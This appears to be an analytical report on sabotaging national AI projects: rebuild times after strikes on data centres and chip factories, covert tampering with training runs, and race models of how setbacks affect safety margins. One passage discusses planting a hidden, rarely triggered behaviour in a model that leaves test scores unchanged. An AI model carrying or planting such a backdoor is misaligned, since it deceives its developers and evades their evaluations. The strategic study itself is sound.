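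Sustained outside control would be much harder to impose on an American or Chinese AI project. Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war, and Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were bombed. The United States and China both have them, so an attacker would run a far greater risk each time it returned to stop repairs. The closest match in the table is Iran after 2021, which had its own experts and spare equipment, and which nobody could force to stop. A smaller country that trains its models on imported chips with foreign engineers would be more like Syria.

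## How long an AI project would take to rebuild

An AI developer can copy its software to other sites before an attack, but it has to replace lost chips, buildings and power connections afterwards. How long that takes depends mainly on whether new chips keep arriving. If they do, a country that has lost nine-tenths of its compute could be back at its old level within a year. If they don't, the shortage could last several years.

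These estimates come from arithmetic and computer modelling. The closest real case is the slow recovery of ordinary commercial data centres that Iran hit in 2026.

### What a developer can copy and what it must replace

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save the state of a training run at intervals so they can resume it after a fault. Those files are several times larger but still easy to copy.

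| Component | Can the developer copy it in advance? | What it needs after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | A surviving copy, and chips to run it on |
| Code and training data | Yes | A surviving copy |
| Research knowledge | Partly, in documents | Staff who remember the rest |
| Staff | No | Recruitment and long training |
| Chips | No | New deliveries, or chips taken from other users |
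| Buildings and cooling | No | New construction, or older sites refitted |
| Power | No | Repaired grid connections or new generators |

Each additional copy of the weights gives spies another place to steal them from, so a developer that worries more about theft than about bombs may keep very few copies.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff as separate inputs to a country's AI capacity. Each has its own delay between a shortage appearing and new capacity arriving, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall if it lacks the power or cooling water to run them. The model is qualitative and gives no delays in months, but it supports the point that the bottleneck determines how long rebuilding takes, as it did in Iran's enrichment chain.

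A developer that saved its AI chips but lost the building that housed them could not simply move them to the nearest data centre. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a rack of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centres cannot run such equipment without being rebuilt.

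### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks with drones that struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to a third data centre, in Bahrain, to damage it. AWS, which rents computing to other companies, immediately warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

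Repairs then took longer than AWS had first suggested. At the end of April both regions were still unable to support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put the time to full recovery at nearly half a year. In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones (clusters of one or more data centres) in the Emirates. It had no date for reopening either region in full, but promised further news on the Emirates in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

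The customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Most of those in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before a second zone there failed in April. Those who had kept their data only in the lost zones lost it permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS had designed its regional services to survive the failure of one zone, not several, so a backup in a nearby zone was not enough.

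An AI developer with distant copies of its weights would be like the luckier customers, except that it would need far more computing power. A bank can rent enough in another country within days, but a developer that has lost one of the world's largest data centres may find nobody with that much to spare.

The six months are a poor guide to how fast a government could rebuild. AWS was working in a war zone, could serve its customers from elsewhere, and had little reason to install expensive equipment while more missiles might hit. A state racing to build superintelligence would accept higher costs. But it would need equipment that was more specialised than AWS's, and more of it.

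### When the developer cannot trust what survives

The victim of a covert attack on software may not know what the attacker changed, or that there was an attack at all, whereas the victim of an air strike can see what it has lost. Backups also offer less protection against a covert attack, because the developer may have backed up the corrupted files along with everything else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that opposes building smarter-than-human AI any time soon, doubts that such attacks would do more than slow a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would probably notice interference before the run ended, and could then go back to the last version they saved before the sabotage.

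How much time a developer loses to sabotage depends on whether it can tell when the attacker got in. Suppose a training run has lasted 100 days when the developer discovers the tampering. If it can show that the attacker got in on day 90, it loses ten days of training plus the time it spends investigating. If it can't, it may have to throw away all 100 days and recheck its code and data before it starts again. It may also have to recheck older models if it used them to produce training data for the new one.

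MIRI's argument works best for tampering that makes the model worse. An attacker could instead plant a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances and leaves the test scores unchanged. Even a false claim of tampering could create doubt, as Delaney points out, and no amount of new hardware would remove it.

Attackers have corrupted calculations before without breaking anything visible. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, describes a program that attackers used against Iran years before Stuxnet. A state almost certainly built it, probably the United States. It spread through networks and altered the results of high-precision calculations. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* links it to software for projects such as nuclear reactors and dams. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a second infected computer might well have got the same wrong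 answer. Security researchers explained the program publicly only in 2026, roughly two decades after it was created.

Malware can also damage machines, but MIRI doubts that it could reach enough of them. It notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips come in different types and belong to different companies, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, cyberattacks and even air strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it. Such exercises mostly reflect what their designers and players already believe, so they add little to the argument.

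### How fast compute grows back

Compute has been growing so quickly that a country may not yet own most of the chips it will use in two years, so destroying today's chips matters less than it seems.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock multiplies by 2.5 each year. Without an attack, it would have 250 units after one year and 625 after two. A strike destroys 90 units and leaves 10, but construction elsewhere continues as planned. The country adds 150 units in the first year and 375 in the second, so it has 160 units after one year and 535 after two. It gets back to 100 units after about eight months.

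A useful way to measure the remaining damage is to ask how long ago the country would have reached its present level if nobody had attacked. Let *g* be the yearly growth factor, *d* the share of the stock that the strike destroys, and *t* the years since the strike. The lag is then

lag = −ln(1 − *d* × *g*^(−*t*)) / ln *g*.

With *g* = 2.5 and *d* = 0.9, the country is 2.5 years behind at the moment of the strike, about 6 months behind after one year and 2 months behind after two.

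That result no longer holds if the attacker also destroys the factories that make the chips. Suppose new deliveries fall to a tenth of what the country had planned. It adds only 15 units of compute in the first year and 37.5 in the second, bringing its total to 25 and then 62.5. Its total stays at a tenth of what it would have been, so the country remains 2.5 years behind for as long as the factories are out of action. If deliveries stop, it falls another year behind with each year that passes.

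| Time since the strike | Lag if 90% of chips are gone | Lag if 90% of deliveries are gone | Lag if both are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | None | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 2 months | 18 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 years | Under 1 month | 2 years | 2.5 years |

Losing data centres sets an AI project back immediately, though the effect fades. The effect of losing factories starts small and grows over time, so an attacker who expected a rival to finish within months would gain almost nothing by bombing factories.

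A project that has caught up on compute has still lost the research it would have done in the meantime. If progress slows in proportion to compute, the loss in the first example is 0.9 / ln 2.5, or about 12 months of work at the normal pace. The true loss may be a little smaller, because researchers can still find better methods with fewer chips. One simulation of AI research suggests that a developer with a tenth of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly, rather than ten, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. With a sixfold slowdown that shrinks as the shortage eases, the loss is about 10 months.

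### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A public model of air and missile strikes applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in much more detail. Overall, its author estimates that destroying compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

The model works with effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a given system, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The calculation has four stages:

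1. It sets the effective compute that a developer would need to reach a milestone, such as superintelligence.
2. It forecasts how much compute each country will have. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's total, and the model lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. It estimates how quickly that compute will lead to better methods.
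4. It removes the compute that a strike would destroy and measures how much later the country reaches the milestone.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Little delay |
| Chip supply alone | The leading chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but little effect late in development |
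| Data centres and chip supply | Both of the above | A similar peak, with less loss of effect over time |
| Sustained attack | Chip supply, 90 percent of existing compute, and 90 percent of what the country adds each month | The longest delay by far |

These results match the simple arithmetic. New chips soon make up for the loss of old ones, unless the attacker stops the country from making or keeping them.

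Timing matters as much as the choice of target. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, none of the scenarios delayed it by more than three years. What appears to be the same model estimated a delay of about seven and a half years for an early attack that cut a leading developer's present and future compute by 90 percent and also hit the chip supply, but only about six months if the attack came just before superintelligence. One to five years is therefore a rough summary of the results, and some estimates fall outside it.

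An attacker would therefore do best to strike early, when it had the least evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous. It would also have to hit several dozen sites, many with more than one building. This would be especially hard for China, which would face more targets than the United States would and has forces less able to reach across an ocean. Destroying the factories that supply America would also cut off many of China's own chips.

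The most important assumption is that the victim keeps racing and its government spends whatever it takes to keep construction on schedule. A country that stopped to negotiate, or whose voters refused to pay, would take longer or never finish. The model therefore estimates how long a determined victim would need to rebuild, but not whether a victim would be that determined.

Other assumptions also make the modelled recovery faster. The model assumes that the attacker destroys compute but kills no researchers, corrupts no software and leaves the victim's earlier discoveries intact. It also assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research. If they don't, better methods would make up for less of the lost hardware and the delays would be longer.

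### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government could also make up for the leading project's lost compute by redirecting chips from other uses. Most AI chips run products for customers or belong to other companies. In the strike model, the government gives its leading developer 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of any compute the country builds later. The developer stops serving customers, who had used 37 percent of its compute, and puts all its compute into research.

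This nearly cancels the delay from a combined strike on data centres and chip factories. Suppose the leading developer owns 25 of a country's 100 units of compute, a share invented for this example. Customers use 37 percent of that, which leaves about 16 units for research. A strike then destroys 90 of the country's units, and the government gives the developer 9 of the remaining 10. The project has lost only 43 percent of its research compute, even though the country has lost 90 percent of its total. If the strike had destroyed half the country's compute, the project would have received 45 units, almost three times what it had before. In this example, the project ends up with more research compute than before unless the strike destroys more than about 82 percent of the country's compute.

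A limited attack could therefore leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The model's author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into taking over the country's chips. This is one of the few ways sabotage might speed up an AI project that was already racing.

Centralisation would be harder than the arithmetic makes it look. The surviving chips would be of different types and in buildings far apart, so engineers would need time to make them work together. The government would be taking them from banks, hospitals and other AI companies during a national emergency, and would probably put the project under closer military control. An attacker that knew where the leading developer trained its models would also hit those sites first.

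A government can pool its chips before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to do so to keep up with the United States, by building clusters of 100,000 or more AI processors for at least one of its developers. A country that had already pooled its chips would have little left to pool after a strike, and its largest clusters would be obvious targets.

### What could lengthen or shorten the delay

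Investors may not want to replace buildings that an enemy has just destroyed. There is a hint of this in the Emirates. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, OpenAI was to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex there, but well over a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease. The delay may have other causes, and the war began only nine months after the announcement. Amazon is still investing in data centres. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026. Private money may move to safer countries, which would help a global company but not a state that wanted the compute within its borders. That state would have to pay for the rebuilding or insure the companies that did it.

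Repeated strikes would do more harm than nervous investors would. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports several attacks on the Gulf sites, and cruise missiles later hit Bahrain again. In the earlier example, an attacker that destroyed nine-tenths of the stock and then nine-tenths of each new delivery would keep the victim 2.5 years behind indefinitely, even if every chip factory were intact. But the attacker would have to continue the strikes for years.

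Advanced chips are the hardest part to replace, because so few companies can supply them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China won't be able to make large numbers of its own advanced chips until the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States tightens its controls. That forecast shows how long a rich and determined state might need to build such an industry without ASML's help. A victim that could still buy ASML's machines would need less time, because it would have to rebuild factories but not reinvent the equipment inside them.

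Delaney describes a nuclear detonation high above a country that would damage its power grid and electronics over a wide area and set AI development back by years. The country would have to repair its electricity supply before it could use new chips, and it might be fighting a nuclear war.

Technical progress could shorten the delay. *Against racing to AGI* expects that developers will eventually be able to advance the most capable AI without large data centres, as algorithms and hardware improve and they learn to train one model across many sites. Destroying a few buildings would then no longer stop the work.

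A state that feared another strike might also put its new data centres underground, as officials in the Emirates have hinted they may do. If it waited until those sites were ready before resuming large training runs, much as Iran seems to have done with enrichment, it would delay its project further.

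## What race models say a setback does to safety

A state that loses a year to sabotage can recover some of that time by reducing its safety margin. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how its rival responds. Researchers study such choices with formal models of races, which show how a competitor's best choice changes with its position but can't forecast how likely a real accident is.

Many race models extend a simple one from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The original model doesn't include sabotage, but a sudden drop in one team's capability can represent an attack.

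### How a lead pays for safety

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

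Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It compares two options:

- **Accept defeat.** The leader avoids disaster with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard.
- **Overtake.** The laggard wins, but with a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so this is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ.

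Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a broader model and adds the laggard's safety level, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. These levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

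One unit of capability in the formula is the amount a project would give up to be completely safe. If complete safety would delay a project by 12 months, a lead of 0.3 is a little under four months. With enmity of 0.5, a leader would need to be six months ahead to choose complete safety. A leader that was 18 months ahead could lose a year and still be far enough ahead to choose it.

### Which side the attack hits

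In this example, the leader has a capability of 0.9, the laggard has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The table shows how three attacks would change that choice. The risks are far too high to be realistic, but the direction of each change is informative.

| Situation | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
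|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Attack on the leader | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Attack on the laggard | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| Attack on the laggard that doubles enmity | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

An attack on the leader makes the race more dangerous because a smaller lead leaves it less time to work on safety. MAIM is mostly about attacks of this kind, in which a state that fears losing sabotages the one about to win.

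A large enough attack on the leader can make the race safer by putting the attacker well ahead. If the leader's capability falls to 0.6, the two sides are tied and neither takes any precautions. If it falls to 0.3, the attacker leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, the same level the victim chose before the attack. If it falls to 0.1, the attacker chooses complete safety. If the original leader was not already completely safe, any setback smaller than twice its lead makes the race more dangerous. An attacker could not easily aim for a particular size of setback, since even after the June 2025 bombing, officials disagreed widely about how far it had set back Iran's nuclear program.

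An attack on the trailing team widens the lead, which makes the race safer unless enmity grows by at least the same proportion. In the example both double, so the gain disappears. Enmity could not rise further because the model caps it at 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a team might hate its rival enough to prefer a disaster to the rival's victory, but they leave that case out of the model.

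The model also gives both teams the same enmity, whereas an attack would probably anger the victim more than the attacker. If each team had its own level of enmity, the formula would include only the laggard's, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. A victim that was still ahead would therefore choose the same safety level however angry it was. If the victim was behind, being angrier would lead it to put more pressure on the leader, which would respond by cutting its precautions.

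A third competitor would reduce the benefit of attacking the laggard, because the lead in the formula is the distance to the nearest rival. If another team had a capability of 0.55, cutting the second-placed team's capability to 0.3 would widen the lead only from 0.3 to 0.35. The leader's safety would rise to 0.7 instead of 1.

The model's main limitation is that only the winner's system can fail. In reality, a country could cause an accident while testing its system, or deploy it even after a rival had got there first. The model therefore leaves out some of the harm in the last row of the table, where the leader's safety level is back at 0.6 but the laggard's has fallen from 0.3 before the attack to 0 after it.

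### Luck, secrecy and the loser's system

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

The number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how reliably the better performer wins. If *m* is 0, all competitors are equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, in which the better performer always wins.

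The last column below comes from solving their equations for the earlier example with *m* = 10, which they treat as high decisiveness. It shows the average of the two states' safety levels, weighted by each state's chance of winning.

| Situation | Winner's safety without luck | Winner's average safety with some luck |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Attack that cuts the leader to 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
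| Attack that leaves the two sides level | 0 | 0.40 |
| Attack on the laggard | 1 | 0.96 |
| Attack on the laggard that doubles enmity | 0.60 | 0.49 |

When luck also affects who wins, attacking the leader does less harm, because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. But the hostility caused by attacking the laggard does more harm. It leaves the race more dangerous than before the attack, whereas without luck it only cancels the safety gained from the leader's wider lead.

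Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races tend to become more decisive as they go on. Early on, researchers are searching among uncertain ideas, so cutting corners may not help much. Near the end, developers know what remains to be done and can finish sooner by skipping checks. They note that American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on nuclear fission in open journals while a bomb still seemed uncertain, and that the United States turned to secrecy and speed once success looked likely. If AI follows this pattern, a late attack would come when shortcuts were most tempting. Under the strike model described earlier, a late attack would also gain the attacker the least time.

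In another version of the same paper's model, the loser's system also contributes to the risk. The more it contributes, the less careful both states become, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. The loser is also more likely to be the weaker state, which tends to take fewer precautions when enmity is high. Attacking the laggard therefore looks less attractive than in the original model. The attack may still make the leader more careful by widening its lead, but the laggard's carelessness now adds to the risk. If enmity is low enough, weak states instead choose complete safety, because they have little chance of winning and still care whether the technology works.

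What each side knows about the damage also matters. Armstrong and colleagues also model the case where each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *e*. The leader in the example again starts with a safety level of 0.6. If a hidden attack cuts its capability to 0.7, its safety falls only to 0.47, because the laggard doesn't know that it could now overtake. If the hidden attack hits the laggard instead, the leader's safety stays at 0.6, because it doesn't know that its lead has grown. These figures are a rough guide at best, since the model assumes that neither side knows anything specific about the other, and an attacker would know something about the damage it had done.

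Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities usually makes a race safer than secrecy does, except when the race is highly decisive. In one set of simulations, secrecy became the safer condition when decisiveness, *m*, reached 6. Openness lets states see the gap between them, and they compete less when it is wide but cut safety sharply when it is narrow.

When rivals keep their progress secret, a state responds to how far behind it thinks it is. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A state recovering from sabotage might make the same mistake if it assumed that its rival had moved far ahead in the meantime.

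### Races that unfold over time

In the models above, each side chooses its safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states instead learn over time. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but also the least understood, so it carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

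In this model, whether a close race is safer than one with a gap depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. When enmity is high and the laggard has a realistic chance of winning, it deploys a system it doesn't fully understand. If it catches up, it can be more careful, so the close race is safer. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win, it holds back until it catches up, so the close race is more dangerous.

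If an attack sets back one of two hostile states that had been level, the victim may deploy prematurely, according to this model, as long as it can still hope to win. In the model, the gap between a leader and a laggard closes because the laggard learns more, so it doesn't follow that closing the gap by attacking the leader would make the race safer. An attack that dragged the leader down to the laggard's level would leave both with only the poorly understood version of the technology. Bombing a data centre would slow further learning but wouldn't erase what a state had already learned.

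Stafford and colleagues also find that a more dangerous technology can lead to fewer disasters. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version as long as the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above that level the laggard can do better by waiting, and above about 20 percent the leader can too. Suspected tampering could have a similar effect, because a victim that distrusted its own AI might wait before deploying it. But the risk in the example rises for both states, whereas only the victim would have this doubt. The example also assumes fairly low enmity, which sabotage would tend to raise.

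*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms' top speed is 1, so a firm that slows from top speed to the pace of safety research gives up 1 − *g* of progress per unit of time. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

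If both firms slow down, each loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival's restraint offsets part of the loss. If only one slows down, it loses (1 − *g*)*α*. These two losses are the thresholds between three outcomes, and with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½ they equal 0.5 and 1. If the risk of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

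Fudenberg and Koh do not consider setbacks, but a setback would seem to have quite different effects in their model than in the original one. If an attack stopped a leader that was two units ahead of safety research, with *g* = ½, the research would catch up after four units of time, unless the laggard was close enough to take over the lead. An attack on the laggard wouldn't lower the risk immediately, because the laggard's system was not the most advanced. It might even raise the risk later by widening the lead. A leader that slows down eventually loses its whole lead to a follower that keeps racing, so a leader with a wider lead has more to lose by slowing down.

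In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider lead always makes the leader more careful or leaves its choice unchanged, because the leader cares only about winning safely and gives up any advantage it doesn't need. Fudenberg and Koh's firms profit from the lead itself, so they want to keep it. A state that wanted lasting military superiority would resemble these firms, while one that only wanted to avoid losing would be more like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

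The model also assumes that safety research continues at the same speed whatever happens to the firms. If the leading project did much of that research, sabotage would slow the research as well as the project. A firm that hides its progress can also build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Two states that had agreed to slow down would therefore find it harder to keep to the agreement if one was rebuilding in secret.

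*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they expect a catastrophe to be very harmful. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A setback to a leader that was willing to pause could therefore narrow the gap and push it back into the race, while a setback to the laggard could encourage the leader to pause without stopping the laggard. Because the model gives racing a fixed risk, it can't show how much safety work a victim would drop, and a victim that was already racing can't become more reckless.

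### Does the fear of disaster hold a victim back?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that fear of a shared disaster does not restrain competitors once a race is under way. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so the choice depends on the prize for being first. On this argument, a sabotaged project would not keep its safety margin just because a disaster would harm it too. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster, serious enough to serve as a warning, would not stop the race.

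Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025. According to Tan's summary, they found that two states can sustain restraint if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since states in their model decide before the race begins, while states in his are already racing. A state recovering from sabotage is closer to Tan's case if its rival continues at full speed, and closer to theirs if the attack leads both sides to stop and negotiate.

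The harms cancel out only if disaster is equally likely whichever side deploys first. A victim that had skipped its tests would have reason to think its own system more dangerous than a careful rival's, and would then have something to lose by deploying first. The laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model faces this choice, which is why it sometimes accepts defeat. Tan also makes the competitors identical, so his model can't show what happens when only one suffers a setback.

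An attack might also change how many projects are competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. If a government responded by giving the surviving chips to a single project, competition within the country would fall, weakening one reason to neglect safety, but competition with the foreign rival would remain.

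### Whether a laggard gambles or gives up

Economists who study innovation make two opposite predictions about a competitor that has fallen behind. The first is that it takes bigger risks. Steady work will not close the gap, so it tries a shortcut that will probably fail, knowing that it would have lost anyway. The second is that it reduces its effort, because working harder would give it too small a chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh trace work on discouraged laggards back to models of research races from the 1980s, including two by Christopher Harris and John Vickers.

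Stafford and colleagues reconcile the predictions by comparing competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have a good chance of winning honestly, so they have less reason to cheat. Those far behind give up. Runners in between are the most likely to cut a corner, because they can still win but only by cheating.

A simplified version of their model shows what moves a state from one group to another. Suppose the laggard expects its rival to win safely if it does nothing. A shortcut would win the race with probability *w*, cause a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise change nothing. Using the same values as before, winning is better than losing by *e*, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − *e*. The gamble therefore pays if

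*w* × *e* > *d* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose the risk of disaster is 11 percent and enmity is 0.5. The laggard gambles if the shortcut has more than an 11 percent chance of winning. If an attack cuts that chance from 39 percent to 9 percent, the laggard no longer gambles. But if the same attack also raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, a 9 percent chance is enough for it to gamble. If enmity is 1, the laggard gambles on any chance of winning, however likely a disaster is. A careless rival also makes the gamble more attractive, because waiting no longer avoids disaster.

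The two predictions also concern different choices. Models of discouragement predict how much a competitor spends, while the calculation above predicts how much risk it takes. Stafford and colleagues leave out the cost of research, so the laggard in their model can keep learning without paying for it. A real state could be both discouraged and reckless, cutting the project's budget and rushing out whatever system it already had.

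For an AI project, the size and duration of the setback would probably matter most. A country that lost most of its chips but kept receiving new ones would soon be competing again, and might well be tempted to take shortcuts on safety. A country that also lost most of its chip deliveries would stay years behind. A firm that far behind would usually leave the market, but a state could quit the race only if it thought it could tolerate its rival's victory.

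Shortcuts also have to save enough time to be worth taking. If a project is 12 months behind and dropping all its remaining safety work would save two months, doing so would barely improve its chances unless luck plays a large part in the race. Sabotage that leaves a project short of chips may also reduce the delay from safety work, since staff waiting for hardware can spend the time on checks that need little compute. None of these models includes that possibility, because in all of them safety slows a project down or makes it wait.

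A setback could also affect the chances of negotiating an end to the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within a middle range. An attack might move the gap into or out of that range.

The models don't establish how high enmity would be after an attack. They also assume that leaders would weigh the odds calmly, which they may not. Experiments can partly test that assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option.

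## What competitors do when they fall behind

In theory, a competitor that has fallen behind might either gamble or give up. Sport and finance offer some evidence, because economists can see who was behind, what they did next and how it turned out. In several of these contests, competitors who were behind but could still win took bigger risks, while those far behind or afraid of losing their jobs were more cautious. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, and none of these competitors had fallen behind because of an attack.

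### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

In a weightlifting competition, each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the best successful attempt in each counts. Athletes must announce the weight before they try to lift it. A heavier weight brings a better place if the lift succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete is willing to take.

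Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, compared these announcements with each athlete's rank at the time. Athletes just behind the leaders took more risk than the leaders did, but those near the bottom took less. In an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then fell. Both predictions about laggards were therefore right, but for athletes at different distances from the lead.

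Athletes systematically underperformed when they ranked closer to the top, even though they had more to gain there. Those just behind the leaders therefore chose ambitious weights when pressure was already making them lift worse, which made the gamble less attractive than it looked.

Christos Genakos, writing for the World Economic Forum (2017), compares such athletes to a drug company that turns to riskier projects when it is losing a patent race. The comparison is reasonable for choosing between a cautious plan and a bold one. It is weaker for safety, because a lifter who fails an attempt loses only his own points, while a developer that skips tests may harm people who never agreed to the risk.

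### Fund managers behind at mid-year

Investment fund managers also compete for rank. Investors tend to put new money into the funds with the best results of the calendar year, and managers earn more when their funds grow. As *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains, a manager who is behind at mid-year therefore has a reason to take more risk in the remaining months.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether funds that fall behind take more risk, using data on 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Partway through each year, they separated the likely winners from the likely losers, then measured how much more each fund's returns fluctuated in the rest of the year than before. Both groups raised their risk, but the losers raised it more. According to a *strategy+business* article about the research, the effect appears over the full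 12 years tested and is much stronger in the last few.

Not every later test has confirmed the finding. The economist Jeffrey Busse repeated the test in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns and found no such pattern, so the original result may partly reflect how risk was measured. Results also vary by period. Between 1990 and 1996, trailing funds took more risk and closed in on the leaders, so the risk seems to have helped them. Between 1997 and 2003, the leading funds raised their risk instead, and they kept their lead.

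Fear of dismissal can make competitors who are behind add less risk than the leaders. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* found that in falling markets, British funds that were ahead at mid-year raised their risk more than those that were behind, whose managers were more worried about their jobs. Ma's *Flow-Performance Relationship and Tournament Behavior in the Mutual Fund Industry* found that whether losing funds add risk depends heavily on how steeply the rewards favour the top performers.

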